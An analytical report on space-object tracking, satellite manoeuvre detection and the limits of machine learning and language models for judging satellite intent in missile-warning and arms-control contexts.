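As of 2 November 2026, ESA counted about 47,360 tracked objects and 15,800 working satellites. The number of working satellites had grown by more than a third in eighteen months, from about 11,600 in ESA's *Space Environment Statistics* (2025). Unmanned Airspace's *Active satellite population “rises 29% in last year to nearly 17,000”* reports an industry estimate of 16,819 working satellites, 11,041 of them in the Starlink network, but only 34,000 tracked objects. The totals for tracked objects probably differ mainly because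 ESA, which combines the US catalogue with a Russian one, includes unidentified objects. Without the 11,087 unidentified objects, its total for the end of 2025 would be 33,877.

Only 45 of the unidentified objects stay below 2,000 km, though about 2,000 more pass through that region. A warning radar therefore mostly detects objects of known origin. But the catalogue is incomplete. ESA's statistical model estimates that there are 68,450 objects larger than 10 cm, at least 21,000 more than the sensors track. New debris can also take time to enter the catalogue. After three break-ups in 2025, surveillance networks reported 79 fragments, but only two were in the catalogue when ESA compiled its report.

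### When a catalogue error becomes a warning error

If a radar has measured a track well, its computer can tell a satellite from a missile without a catalogue, because a satellite's path misses the ground. The catalogue helps most in the first seconds, when the speed and direction are still uncertain. A satellite in a circular orbit 400 km up moves at 7.67 km a second. If it moved 118 m a second (1.5%) slower, its path would meet the ground even without air resistance. Until the radar can measure speed that precisely, the track alone can't rule out an impact, but a catalogue entry showing that a satellite is due at that place and time can explain the track.

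If a satellite's catalogue entry is out of date, the satellite arrives early or late and the computer detects an object it cannot match to the catalogue. A few more seconds of tracking usually show that the object is in orbit. Objects about to fall out of orbit are harder to tell from missiles, because their paths do meet the ground. In 1979 the Mount Hebo radar reported one such object, a rocket body, as a submarine-launched missile. About five catalogued or otherwise known objects re-entered each day in 2025, although probably few of them crossed a warning radar's view in their last minutes.

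The opposite error would be to dismiss a real warhead as a known satellite. ESA counted 25,060 objects that stay in low orbit. If they were spread evenly between 200 and 2,000 km up, the chance that at least one was within 100 km of a given warhead would be about 8%. A program that accepted any track within 100 km of a predicted position would dismiss about one warhead in 12. With a limit of 10 km, it would dismiss about one in 12,000. Comparing speed and direction as well as position would remove nearly all of these false matches, since a warhead on an intercontinental arc moves more slowly than a satellite at the same height. An accurate catalogue also helps prevent missed warheads, because it allows the program to use tighter limits.

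### Detecting faint objects

Radars usually detect faint objects by applying a matched filter and a threshold. Orbiting objects complicate this because they move so fast that their Doppler shift changes while the radar is still adding up echoes. During one 1.28-second look by the Australian radar, the echo from a satellite about 1,000 km away changed frequency by about 20 Hz, which spread it over about 25 frequency cells. The processor now tries hundreds of possible rates of change, reverses each one, and keeps any that concentrates the echo. This improvement comes from physics and faster computers, not a learned model. Hennessy and colleagues write that without this step their radar would miss most objects, however long it looked.

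A catalogue makes detection easier too. Vierinen, Scholtz and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting space objects with Earth-observation radar satellites*, searched recordings from Europe's Sentinel-1 satellites, which map the ground by radar, for objects that had crossed the beam. They identified 76 objects using catalogue orbits. For one piece of debris, they had to test about 13,000 combinations of distance, speed and acceleration in each group of 16 pulses. Without the catalogue they had to test about 4.6 billion, so they tried this blind search on only two pieces of debris, and found both.

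Searching more combinations also gives noise more chances to cross the threshold. Each combination involves 64 frequency tests. If these tests were independent and the search were allowed one false alarm per thousand groups of pulses, the formula for exponential noise gives a threshold of about 21 times the mean noise with the catalogue and 33 times without it. An unknown object, such as new debris or a satellite that someone has moved, would therefore need an echo about 1.6 times as strong as a known one.

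Ahuja, Crowther and colleagues (2026), in *First Experimental Results of Space Object Detection Using the InteRFeX Array*, used the catalogue in the same way to detect the International Space Station. Their antennas in South Australia transmit nothing and instead pick up FM radio broadcasts reflected from the station. The catalogue orbit determines the direction the array receives from. Compared with that orbit, the measurements were off by about 1 km in the length of the signal's path and 0.45 degrees in direction.

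Machine learning could help to find patterns that a simple threshold misses. Trotter, Eren and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Satellites in Radio-Frequency Data via Semi-Supervised Learning*, worked with three hours of data from ALTAIR, a US radar on a Pacific atoll. They divided the data into 2,727 spectra of four seconds each. Few spectra contain a satellite and experts have little time to label them, so the researchers first used a method that needs no labels. It treats the data as a table **X** and looks for two smaller tables with no negative numbers such that

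**X** ≈ **W** · **H**.

Each column of **W** is a recurring pattern, such as a satellite's bright spot or the ordinary glow of the ionosphere. **H** gives the strength of each pattern in each spectrum. To choose the number of patterns, the program repeats the calculation on slightly altered copies of the data and rejects any number for which the patterns vary too much between copies. Experts then name the patterns, and a set of decision trees learns to assign new spectra to them.

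This method saves experts a great deal of labelling, but the test data are too limited to show how well it detects objects. Trotter and colleagues checked it against catalogue orbits, and their held-out test data contained 12 known Starlink satellites. Even a program that detected all 12 could have a true detection rate as low as 78%, at the 95% confidence level. The recording was meant to support the search for very small objects, but Starlink satellites are large. A fair comparison with the classical method would also set both to the same false-alarm rate.

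### Matching unidentified tracks

The physics-based way to match a track to an orbit is to divide the difference between the measured and predicted positions by the expected error. Suppose the catalogue predicts an object's position to within about 2 km along its path and 100 m to either side. A track 3 km ahead of the prediction is 1.5 times the expected error away, so it could well be the same object. A track 500 m to one side is closer, but it is five times the expected error away, so it almost certainly belongs to something else. In general, the program calculates ΔᵀS⁻¹Δ, where Δ is the list of differences and *S* is their covariance matrix, and rejects the match if the result is too large.

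Tracks that match no catalogued object are harder to handle, because the software has to work out which of them belong together. A thousand unmatched tracks form 499,500 pairs. If one unrelated pair in 10,000 fitted a plausible orbit, the catalogue would gain about 50 false entries. Centres therefore wait for further tracks to confirm an orbit. ESA notes that some objects move too unpredictably for anyone to link their observations, so they stay out of the catalogue.

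Engineers could train a model on pairs of tracks known to come from the same object, then use it to choose which new pairs to check with a full orbit calculation. The model could also compare features that orbit calculations ignore, such as how the strength of the echo varies as the object turns. It would mainly save computing time, since an orbit calculation would still have to confirm each pair. It would also learn mostly from satellites that are easy to track, while the unmatched tracks come disproportionately from objects that move unpredictably. Engineers would have to measure its accuracy on those difficult objects, because its accuracy on ordinary satellites would be a poor guide to how well it handles them.

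### Correcting for air drag

Low satellites move through very thin air, which slows them. According to SIDC's *What floats around, comes around*, an article from a Belgian solar research centre, the density rises so quickly below about 160 km that a satellite there can't recover and burns up. Higher up the effect is small but adds up. The standard formula for the deceleration is

a = ½ · ρ · v² · C · A/m,

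where ρ is the density of the air, *v* the speed, *C* a drag coefficient of about 2.2, *A* the area facing forward and *m* the mass. The density is the hardest of these to predict, because the upper atmosphere expands when the Sun is active.

ESA treats a 355 kg satellite with an area of 6 m² as typical. At an altitude of 500 km, where the air density is 5 × 10⁻¹³ kg/m³, drag decelerates it by about 5 × 10⁻⁷ m/s². An error δa in this deceleration shifts the predicted position along the orbit by (3/2) · δa · t² after a time *t*. If the assumed density is wrong by 15%, the prediction is off by 0.9 km after one day, 8 km after three days and 44 km after a week.

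Machine learning could be used to correct physics-based predictions of an object's orbit. Engineers would record the errors in past predictions, train a model to forecast the error from recent solar activity and the object's own history, and subtract that forecast from the next prediction. This could work well if an object's errors repeat, for example because the catalogue lists the wrong area for it. It would be least reliable during a large solar storm, when drag changes most and the training data contain few similar days. Many satellites would then arrive off schedule at once, and a warning centre would have the most unexplained tracks.

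### What a collision probability means

Orbit predictions also warn satellite operators of close approaches. The probability of a collision depends on two things, the predicted miss distance *d* and the uncertainty σ in that distance. If the uncertainty is the same in every direction across the line of approach, and *R* is the combined radius of the two objects, then approximately

P = (R² / 2σ²) · exp(−d² / 2σ²).

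The probability of a collision can be low because the predicted miss distance is large compared with the uncertainty in the objects' positions, or because their possible positions are spread over a wide area. Take two objects with a combined radius of 5 m and a predicted miss of 200 m. With an uncertainty of 50 m, the probability is about 2 in a million, because the prediction is precise enough to make a hit very unlikely. With 200 m, it rises to 190 in a million. With 2,000 m, it falls to 3 in a million, because the objects could be almost anywhere and are unlikely to be in the same spot. A low probability can therefore mean that the satellite is safe or that the orbits are poorly known. Public catalogues give orbits without uncertainties, as Vierinen and colleagues point out, so an operator needs other data to do this calculation.

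US forces send operators messages about each predicted close approach, giving positions, speeds and uncertainties. ESA usually receives about three messages a day over the week before the closest approach. Many operators consider moving a satellite if the risk of collision reaches 1 in 10,000, and ESA's thresholds in low orbit range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000.

### The collision-avoidance competition

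ESA released 199,082 messages from its records as a public test of machine learning, described in *Spacecraft Collision Avoidance Challenge* (Uriot, Abay and colleagues, 2020). The messages covered 15,321 close approaches between 2015 and 2019. Teams had to predict the risk stated in the last message for each case, using only messages from at least two days before the closest approach, when operators must decide whether to move the satellite. Only 30 approaches ended with a risk of 1 in 10,000 or more, and 515 with a risk of at least 1 in a million, the organisers' threshold for high risk. The organisers had removed the messages that preceded any avoidance manoeuvre, which excluded some of the most dangerous cases.

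The score had two parts. One was the average squared error in the logarithm of the risk, for high-risk events only. A prediction ten times too high or too low counted as an error of 1. The organisers divided this by

F₂ = 5pq / (4p + q),

where *p* is the share of high-risk predictions that were right and *q* the share of high-risk events that the team caught. This formula penalises a missed danger more than a false alarm. A lower total score was better.

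The organisers compared the entries with a simple rule that uses the latest known risk as the forecast. Only 12 of 97 teams beat the rule's score of 0.694.

| Forecast | Score (lower is better) | Squared error on high-risk events | F₂ (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest known risk | 0.694 | 0.513 | 0.739 |
| Winning team | 0.556 | 0.407 | 0.733 |
| Runner-up | 0.571 | 0.437 | 0.765 |
| Third place, a neural network | 0.585 | 0.441 | 0.753 |

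The winners estimated the size of the risk better than the simple rule did, but were slightly worse at separating high risks from low. They first tried standard machine-learning methods, which did well on the training data but badly on the test. They then used a short list of hand-set rules, such as raising any risk slightly below the threshold to a value just above it, and adjusted some predictions by hand. These rules suited the test, in which 7% of events were high-risk, compared with 0.8% of the comparable training events. When Uriot and colleagues reshuffled the events many times and tried the rules again, the F₂ score was 14% worse than the simple rule's.

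Uriot and colleagues also trained their own models on the reshuffled data. These reached an average F₂ of 0.607, compared with 0.600 for the simple rule, a gain of 1.3%. They call this the strongest evidence so far that learning works on the problem, and their statistical test found the difference significant. That test probably overstates the certainty, because all the reshuffles drew on the same 216 high-risk events. The scores also varied between reshuffles by about six times the gain.

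The simple rule is hard to beat because the latest risk estimate already incorporates the physics and all the measurements so far. Later changes come mostly from new measurements, which nobody can know in advance. All ten leading teams missed the same 11 of the 150 high-risk test events. In those 11, the risk jumped with no earlier trend and the positions were very uncertain. A model that gave a range of possible risks would at least have warned the operator that the risk was uncertain.

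*Towards Automated Satellite Conjunction Management with Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) describes a neural network that gives a range of forecasts for a close approach between objects in orbit. It was trained on the European Space Agency's set of collision warnings because that was the only public one. *Spacecraft Collision Risk Assessment with Probabilistic Programming* (2020) addresses the shortage of data with a simulator, calibrated on real warnings, that can generate artificial close approaches. A model trained on these would inherit any errors in the simulator.

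*GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), a more recent paper from the Los Angeles company MSBAI, reports that the company's learned model scored highest of five methods at assessing collision risk, ahead of language models trained for the task. MSBAI tested its own product, so an independent trial against the latest-known-risk rule would be more convincing. The model can propose and rank, but a conventional orbit calculation makes the final decision because, the researchers argue, the model can be confidently wrong about conditions absent from its training data.

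### What operating sensors use

Public information about working space-surveillance systems shows plenty of automation but little machine learning. *Space AI* (Wang, 2025), a survey of artificial intelligence in space, cites Starlink's growing reliance on automated collision avoidance, but such automation can follow fixed rules instead of using a learned model. Trotter and colleagues used recordings from a major US radar, but their method is research and not part of the radar's daily work. The experimental Australian radar detects objects with a constant false alarm rate (CFAR) rule.

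The newest large sensor is the Deep-Space Advanced Radar Capability, a network of three ground sites that the United States, Australia and the United Kingdom are building together. It tracks objects out to geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 km up, where satellites keep pace with the Earth's rotation and many missile-warning satellites operate. An object there returns an echo about 1.6 million times weaker than it would at 1,000 km. According to the U.S. Space Force's *New Deep Space Radar Capability Employed Early*, US Space Command received approval to start using the system in September 2025, before the formal acceptance tests were complete. Crews run it from Eglin in Florida. The Space Force says the system has higher sensitivity, better accuracy, more capacity and more agile tracking, but does not mention machine learning. Better antennas, more power and conventional processing could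 provide all four improvements.

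## Detecting satellite manoeuvres and judging their purpose

A satellite's catalogued orbit becomes wrong as soon as its operator fires the thrusters without announcing it. When the satellite next appears away from its predicted position, the surveillance centre has to decide whether the satellite manoeuvred or the prediction was poor. If it did manoeuvre, governments may also want to know why, especially if it moved towards another country's missile-warning satellite.

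### The standard test

The usual test for a manoeuvre uses ΔᵀS⁻¹Δ, the same number used to match tracks to orbits. It scales the difference between measured and predicted positions, Δ, by the expected errors, *S*. Once the centre is sure which satellite it is observing, it can attribute a large value to a manoeuvre. For positions in three dimensions, *Improved Uncooperative Spacecraft Maneuver Detection with Space-based Optical Observations* (Mao, Liu and Chen, 2025) uses a limit of 3.38 on the square root of this number, which covers about 99% of ordinary errors.

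At that limit, a centre that tested 10,000 satellites once a day would flag about 100 that had only coasted. Raising the limit to 4.03 cuts the false-flag rate to one in a thousand, or about ten a day, but misses more small burns. If predictions are accurate to 1 km in each direction after a day, the test with the higher limit detects a burn of 1.5 cm/s along the orbit slightly more than half the time, and a burn of 1 cm/s only about one time in eight.

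The test works only if *S* is right. If a solar storm doubled the prediction errors in every direction and the centre did not revise *S*, false flags would rise from ten a day to about 2,500. In *Maneuver Detection via a Confidence Dominance Maneuver Indicator*, Zhou, Armellin and colleagues (2025) criticise simple threshold tests for depending heavily on the quality of the earlier orbit and on measurement noise, and add that a hand-chosen threshold may not suit other situations.

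Ten false flags a day are few compared with the number of real manoeuvres. According to Mao and colleagues, SpaceX reported 49,384 collision-avoidance manoeuvres by Starlink satellites between December 2023 and May 2024, about 270 a day. Most flags reaching an analyst would be correct but of no military interest.

### Stronger tests without machine learning

Many satellites now use electric thrusters, which push gently for a long time, but simpler methods of estimating manoeuvres treat every burn as instantaneous. In a simulation by Mao and colleagues, this simplification gave an average position error of about 4 m over the day around a five-minute burn, but 2.5 km for a 40-minute burn. Their method tries many start and end times, keeps the orbits that fit later observations, and chooses the one that needs the least fuel. They tested it on real manoeuvres by two European satellites, Sentinel-3A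 and Sentinel-6A. The least-fuel assumption suits civilian operators, but an operator who wanted to mislead observers could waste fuel on purpose.

Zhou and colleagues' program tests for manoeuvres over a range of assumed uncertainties and combines the results, rather than relying on a single threshold. From all the starting orbits that the earlier data plausibly allow, it finds the one that best explains the new observation without a burn. If even that orbit fits worse than the assumed uncertainty permits, the program flags a manoeuvre. In simulations of spacecraft between the Earth and the Moon, it was up to 99.33% accurate, at least 10% better than the three methods they compared it with.

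*Reference-Filter-Driven Transition Probabilities for IMM-Based Satellite Maneuver Detection* (Han, Choi and Kong, 2026) improves a common method for detecting manoeuvres by satellites under continuous observation. The method runs two models side by side, one for a coasting satellite and one for a manoeuvring satellite, and updates the probability of each with every observation. It also relies on an assumed manoeuvre rate. If the rate is too low, the program misses small burns, and if it is too high, the program reports burns that did not happen. Earlier researchers adjusted the rate using the program's own output, which created a feedback loop. Han and colleagues instead adjust it using a separate filter that always assumes the satellite is coasting.

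In simulations, four satellites in low orbit observed a geostationary satellite once a minute for 400 minutes. The simulations included 50 runs of each burn and 500 runs with no burn.

| Method | Runs with no burn that gave a false report | 1 m/s burn along the orbit: detected | 1 m/s burn across the orbit: detected | 3 m/s burn along the orbit: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two models, fixed manoeuvre rate | 11% | 6% | 6% | 16% |
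| Two models, rate adjusted from their own output | 2% | 0% | 2% | 40% |
| One coasting model with a threshold | 2% | 56% | 98% | 98% |
| Two models, rate adjusted by a separate filter | 3% | 80% | 98% | 100% |

The plain threshold test did nearly as well as the new method in three of the four columns, and much better than the more elaborate methods that Han and colleagues set out to improve. The new method took a median of four minutes to detect a 10 m/s burn, but 107 minutes to detect a 1 m/s burn along the orbit. Ground telescopes can detect burns of a few centimetres a second, but only at the next observation, which may be hours or days later.

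Each run covered only about six hours, so a false report in 3% of runs amounts to about one every nine days for a satellite under constant observation. Han and colleagues write that geostationary satellites make a real correction every one or two weeks, so false reports could be about as common as true ones.

### Learning a satellite's habits

Machine learning can add knowledge of each satellite's normal behaviour, which analysts call its pattern of life. A geostationary satellite drifts under the pull of the Sun and Moon and the uneven shape of the Earth, and its operator corrects the drift on a schedule that depends on its thrusters. *Advancing AI Challenges for the United States Department of the Air Force* (Prothmann, Gadepally and colleagues, 2025) contrasts Horizons 3E, which fires electric thrusters twice a day, with Galaxy 17, which uses chemical thrusters every week or two. A model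 that has learned these schedules could label a flagged manoeuvre as routine.

A sequence model takes in a satellite's positions over weeks or months and labels each moment, for example as drifting or as holding position with electric thrusters. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Satellite Pattern-of-Life Identification*, argue that rules written by experts can't keep up with the number of satellites and vary too much from one satellite to another. Their diffusion model starts with random labels and refines them step by step to fit the positions. They report that it outperformed existing methods on real satellites. Their earlier method, which combined physical rules with machine learning, was accurate in tests but failed in use when the time between observations varied.

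A public competition run by MIT in 2024 tested how well such models carry over from simulated to real data. The organisers supplied 2,000 simulated and 402 real six-month records of geostationary satellites. The winning team's F₂ score was 0.95 on the public test and 0.81 on the private one. The private test contained 372 of the real records, so teams had only 30 real records to work with before it. Prothmann and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to moving from mostly simulated training data to noisier real data.

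High scores on simulated data alone should carry little weight. Grosvenor and colleagues trained a manoeuvre classifier for their company's product on 200,396 simulated records, and report precision and recall between 0.95 and 1.00 for each of three classes: no manoeuvre, a change of altitude, and a large change of speed. The orbital changes in these classes differ so much in size that a threshold on the prediction error might separate them nearly as well, but Grosvenor and colleagues do not report that comparison.

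### Odd movements as a warning of war

Kurtenbach, Manly and Metzinger (2025), in *Applying Deep Learning to Anomaly Detection of Russian Satellite Activity*, looked for signs of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine in Russian satellites' orbits. They trained a separate neural network for each of 2,544 Russian objects, using public orbit data up to 23 August 2021. Each network learned to compress and then reproduce the object's usual orbital values, and the program flagged any value the network reproduced badly. It flagged 0.19% of observations in a baseline period from February to August 2021, 3.01% in the six months before the invasion, and 27.83% in the two years after it. They conclude that such a rise could help warn of future wars.

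The study does not support that conclusion, because the baseline period is the last six months of the training data. A network usually reproduces the data it was trained on better than later data, even when the satellites' behaviour does not change. Flags rose from 671 in August 2021 to 4,297 in September, the first full month outside the training data, and kept rising. Solar activity also increased over these years, which changed the drag on low satellites. Kurtenbach and colleagues did not run the same method on another country's satellites, or on a year without a war, which would have shown whether the increase was related to the invasion.

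They also found that one small category of satellites behaved oddly just before the invasion, mainly because of the student-built satellite SamSat 218D. Its number of orbits per day rose rapidly until early March 2022, as happens when a satellite is falling out of orbit. The deep model (F1 score 0.764) had little advantage over an isolation forest (0.758), a much simpler method that scores a value by how easily random splits separate it from the rest. Both scores measured agreement with a basic statistical rule for outliers, not with real manoeuvres.

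### Telling an inspection from a formation

Kwon and Yoon (2026) argue in *PairWatch* that detecting hostile approaches requires comparing two satellites, because the target may do nothing unusual and the approaching satellite may look normal on its own. Their network takes two weeks of relative motion between a pair and scores how poorly it can reproduce that motion from what it learned in training. They assumed that an inspecting satellite comes close and then retreats, so they designed the network to treat the two phases as related. They withheld the distance between the satellites from the network because many harmless pairs fly close together.

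The test included 11 real approaches by Russian inspector satellites between 2017 and 2020. PairWatch was the only one of the nine detectors to score all 11 above all 82 ordinary harmless cases. The older methods, including some based only on physics, did clearly worse. One neural network had the best score on the full test, but largely because it had learned to recognise the simulator that produced the artificial approaches.

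The sample is small. Kwon and Yoon resampled these cases 1,000 times and found complete separation every time, but that was guaranteed because the separation is complete in the original data. Detecting 11 out of 11 is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 76%. Raising no false alarms in 82 cases is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%, which would mean over 2,000 false alarms in their proposed scan of 60,000 pairs.

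The network failed on TerraSAR-X and TanDEM-X, two German radar satellites that fly as close as 120 m apart to map the Earth. Kwon and Yoon measured the chance that a detector scores a real approach above one of these harmless cases. Guessing would give 0.5, and every neural network they tested scored about 0.60. They explain that the two satellites approach and separate just as an inspector satellite does, and that the only difference is the intent of the mission, which is not in the motion data.

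Kwon and Yoon also tested the network on Shijian-21, a Chinese satellite that came within 1 km of a dead Chinese BeiDou navigation satellite in January 2022 and towed it out of the crowded geostationary belt. The network gave this pair a higher score than any ordinary harmless pair. It correctly detected an unusual approach, but the approach was not hostile by Kwon and Yoon's own definition, which requires a target that belongs to someone else. They nevertheless treat the result as evidence that their method works on other countries' satellites.

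### AstroMind: asking language models why a satellite moved

If a satellite's motion does not reveal its intent, other evidence might, such as the operator's announcements, the satellite's history or news reports. Language models can combine text with numbers, and Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how well the models do this for spacecraft in a benchmark called *AstroMind*. The researchers built 133 scenarios from simulated orbits fitted to real observations and added sensor noise and gaps. They then wrote accompanying texts ranging from official statements to social-media rumours, some of them contradictory.

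The 399 questions are of three types. In 66, the model must infer intent, for example by choosing between routine station-keeping, a change of position along the orbit, a rendezvous approach and an anti-satellite attack. In 241, it estimates a quantity such as the size of a burn. In the other 92, it assesses the threat to another country's satellite. Another language model graded the explanations and matched free-form answers to the answer key. The models tested had at most 32 billion parameters, small enough that a satellite might one day run them.

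| Model and size (billions of parameters) | Intent questions right | Threat questions right | Numerical answers that could be scored, out of 241 | Median error in those answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (32) | 67.7% | 49.4% | 111 | 0.5% |
| QwQ (32) | 56.3% | 66.7% | 60 | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS (20) | 64.6% | 59.1% | 136 | 1.0% |
| Gemma-3 (27) | 56.9% | 46.7% | 135 | 85% |
| Llama-3 (8) | 19.7% | 18.5% | 125 | 99% |

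The best model misjudged intent in nearly a third of cases, and no model was best at both intent and threat. With only about 65 intent questions, the top score has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so the ranking of the leading models is uncertain. QwQ's near-perfect numerical answers are misleading, because it often repeated values already given in the scenario text. Much larger models might do better, but Liu and colleagues did not test any.

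The quality of the explanations was a poor guide to accuracy. The grading model rated GPT-OSS's reasoning highest, although QwQ answered more threat questions correctly. An officer who trusted the most convincing explanation could choose the less accurate model. Liu and colleagues also had three small models check their own work step by step. Their scores improved on most measures, but one model's threat answers became slightly less accurate.

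Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark omits deliberate deception and has no scores from human analysts for comparison. A further problem is that they assigned each type of behaviour a distinct pattern of motion, so each scenario has a correct intent that the evidence supports. In reality, two very different purposes can produce the same motion, as the German satellites show. A government planning an attack would also choose a motion with an innocent explanation and issue a statement to match.

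### Sensors with two jobs

Misjudging intent is most dangerous when the target is part of a country's nuclear warning system. *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), by the physicist James Acton, analyses this danger as a result of "entanglement", the mixing of nuclear and conventional military systems. The infrared satellites that give the United States strategic and theatre warning also help its missile defences to intercept conventional missiles. In a regional war, China or Russia would have good reason to disable them so that its conventional missiles could get through. The US government might see this as an attempt to blind it before a nuclear strike.

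Acton argues that escalation is possible even if nobody misreads the attack. A government that feared the war might turn nuclear could decide to act while it still had the sensors it needed to limit the damage, or before it lost the ability to retaliate. US and Russian policies support this argument. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review lists attacks on warning systems among the non-nuclear attacks that might lead the United States to use nuclear weapons. Russia's published policy includes attacks on sites whose loss would undermine its nuclear response.

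Entanglement could also prevent attacks, since an opponent may leave a satellite alone because of its nuclear role. This works only if the opponent knows about the role and cares more about nuclear risk than about winning the regional war. A larger fleet would also reduce the danger, because losing one of several dozen warning satellites would be less alarming than losing one of four, which could open a gap in coverage.

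The closest real test so far was Ukraine's drone strike on the Russian warning radars at Armavir, near the Black Sea, on 23 May 2024. A few days later, a drone attacked another warning radar at Orsk, well over 1,000 km from Ukraine. US officials told reporters they were concerned because these radars warn of nuclear attack and had not supported Russia's war in Ukraine. A Ukrainian official said Russia used them to watch Ukrainian drones and missiles.

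The geometry supports part of Ukraine's claim. A drone flying 100 m above the ground drops below a radar's horizon after about 36 km, so Armavir could not have tracked drones over Ukraine. A short-range ballistic missile that climbs to 50 km stays above the horizon out to about 800 km, and Crimea is roughly 550 km from Armavir, so Armavir might have detected such missiles near the top of their flight. The claim is much weaker for the Orsk radar, which faces Central Asia and China, away from Ukraine.

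There is no public sign that Russia raised its nuclear alert in response. This suggests that a strike on a warning radar does not always lead to escalation, but it is weak evidence against Acton's argument. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had little reason to see the attacks as preparation for a Ukrainian nuclear strike. Moscow might have reacted very differently if US missiles had hit the same radars.

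### Would better monitoring calm suspicion?

On the hopeful view, better monitoring would reassure governments, which assume the worst about movements they can't explain. If software can show that a satellite near a warning satellite is making its usual weekly correction, officials have no reason to protest. Prompt detection would also give them time to ask the other government about a manoeuvre. A satellite closing from 50 km at 10 m/s would take about 83 minutes to arrive. In Han and colleagues' simulation, a burn of that size took about four minutes to detect, which would leave more than an hour.

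Software might report a purpose when the evidence supports only a movement. In a crisis, officials already expect hostility, and a label such as "rendezvous approach, high threat" would reinforce that expectation. They might then move the warning satellite out of danger. The other side's software would flag that manoeuvre and could label it as preparation for war. The anomaly study of Russian satellites shows that a model can flag more anomalies simply because its training data are getting old, which could easily start this sequence.

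The published results give more reason for hope than fear as long as the software only detects manoeuvres and recognises routine ones, though even these abilities have had few tests on real data. None of these studies shows that software can reliably infer a hostile purpose. A warning centre would do better to receive the measured movement, the satellite's past behaviour and the possible harmless explanations than a single verdict on intent. This would leave officials with more uncertainty, but it would reflect the limits of the evidence.

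### Rules on close approaches

If governments agreed on a minimum distance from one another's warning satellites, anyone with good sensors could detect a breach without guessing its purpose. In 2021 Acton and two Carnegie colleagues proposed such keep-out zones around satellites in high orbits. Han and colleagues' method had a typical position error of 0.75 km in the first hour after a 1 m/s burn, which would be accurate enough to monitor a zone tens of kilometres wide.

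The zone could not be much wider than that in geostationary orbit, where satellites from different countries can be close together. Operators usually keep a satellite within about a tenth of a degree of its assigned longitude, which is 74 km at that height. A rule would also need exceptions for satellites that drift past after a failure, and it would not stop an attack from the ground or by radio jamming.

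No binding rule sets how far apart satellites must stay. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires states to show due regard for one another's activities and to consult before causing harmful interference, but it sets no distance. In 2019 the United Nations adopted 21 voluntary guidelines on the long-term sustainability of space activities. In 2021 the US defence secretary told American forces to keep a safe separation from other satellites, without publishing a figure. CONFERS, an industry group, has published recommended practices for companies that service satellites in orbit. Liu and colleagues used its criteria to define behaviours in AstroMind.

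Negotiations on military satellites have made little progress. A UN working group on responsible behaviour in space ended in 2023 without an agreed report, and a successor group has a mandate until 2028. Russia and China want a treaty banning weapons in space. The United States objects that nobody could verify such a ban and that it would not cover missiles launched from the ground. Defining a weapon would also be difficult because any satellite that can dock with another can also ram it.

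Two older agreements between Washington and Moscow come closer to protecting warning satellites. In New START, each side promised not to interfere with the satellites the other used to verify the treaty, but that promise lapsed with the treaty. A 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war requires each government to notify the other immediately if it detects signs of interference with its missile-warning systems and the interference could create such a risk. That agreement has no expiry date, but China is not a party to it.

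## Combining radar and satellite data

A missile-warning centre receives data from infrared satellites and radars, and a program can combine them at several points between the sensor and the final report. Combining them early can help the program detect fainter missiles, but an officer can still see what each sensor detected on its own if they are combined late. The American practice of confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor depends on keeping those detections separate, so combining the data early can weaken that check.

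### Signals, tracks or verdicts

At the signal level, the program combines measurements before any software has applied a detection threshold. At the track level, each sensor detects objects and works out their paths, and the program then matches and merges the paths. At the verdict level, each sensor's software decides whether it has found a missile, and the program only compares the answers. Wei and colleagues point out that raw signals need high-capacity links if the sensors are far apart, while verdicts need little capacity and can arrive at different times.

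A satellite measures the brightness of a pixel and a radar measures the strength of an echo, so the program can't simply add the two. It can convert each measurement *x* into a score:

score = ln [ p(x | missile) / p(x | no missile) ].

Suppose a satellite reading is 20 times as likely with a missile as without one, and a radar reading is 10 times as likely. If the sensors' errors are independent, the two readings together are 200 times as likely with a missile as without one. In natural logarithms, this multiplication becomes an addition, 3.0 + 2.3 = 5.3.

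Newman and Mitzel (2013), in *Upstream Data Fusion*, calculated what a program gains by combining sensor data earlier. They assumed two identical sensors whose readings average 0 for noise and 3.16 for a target, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases.

| Rule for reporting a target | False alarms per 10,000 readings, at 80% detection | Targets detected, at 1.4 false alarms per 10,000 readings |
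|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 100 | 32% |
| Both sensors must report | 8 | 67% |
| Add the two readings | 1.4 | 80% |

Adding the sensors' readings works better because a strong reading from one can make up for a weak reading from the other. Newman and Mitzel, at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, write that field trials have repeatedly shown such gains. Their most developed system looks for mobile ground targets. They say its 2006 trial produced very few false alarms, but they don't give a rate.

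The same property is a weakness if one sensor is badly wrong. In this example, the program reports a target when the two readings add up to more than 5.13. A glint of sunlight that gave the satellite a reading of 9 would trigger a report even if the radar's reading were −3. The rule that both sensors must report requires each reading to be above 1.91, so the radar's low reading would prevent the report. A designer who prefers to add the readings can cap each one, for example at 4, so that neither sensor can trigger a report by itself, though this slightly reduces sensitivity.

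Combining classifications from several radars does not always improve accuracy. Wei and colleagues tried four ways of combining the classifications of five simulated radars, and average accuracy rose by 0.3 to 8.5 percentage points over the best single radar. But when they used decision trees as the classifier, one of the four methods reduced accuracy from 89.5% for the best radar to 79.0% for all five together, because the weaker radars outweighed the best one.

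### What combining does for speed

Newman and Mitzel also expect combined data to produce earlier reports. If a program stores a signal from one sensor that fell just short of its reporting threshold, it may need only a faint signal from another to reach that threshold. This is of limited help with an intercontinental missile, because satellites and radars detect it at different times, and combining data cannot provide a radar echo while the missile is below the horizon.

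Satellite data can instead narrow the area the radar has to search. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a radar searches a million cells in each scan, with a false-alarm rate of one in a million per cell. A satellite track narrows the search to 1,000 cells. The radar can then accept a rate of one in a thousand per cell and still have about one false alarm per scan. This lowers its detection threshold from 13.8 to 6.9 times the mean noise. An echo that averages 20 times the noise and fluctuates randomly would then cross the threshold on 72% of looks instead of 52%. Alternatively, the radar could detect the same object on 52% of looks from about 20% farther away.

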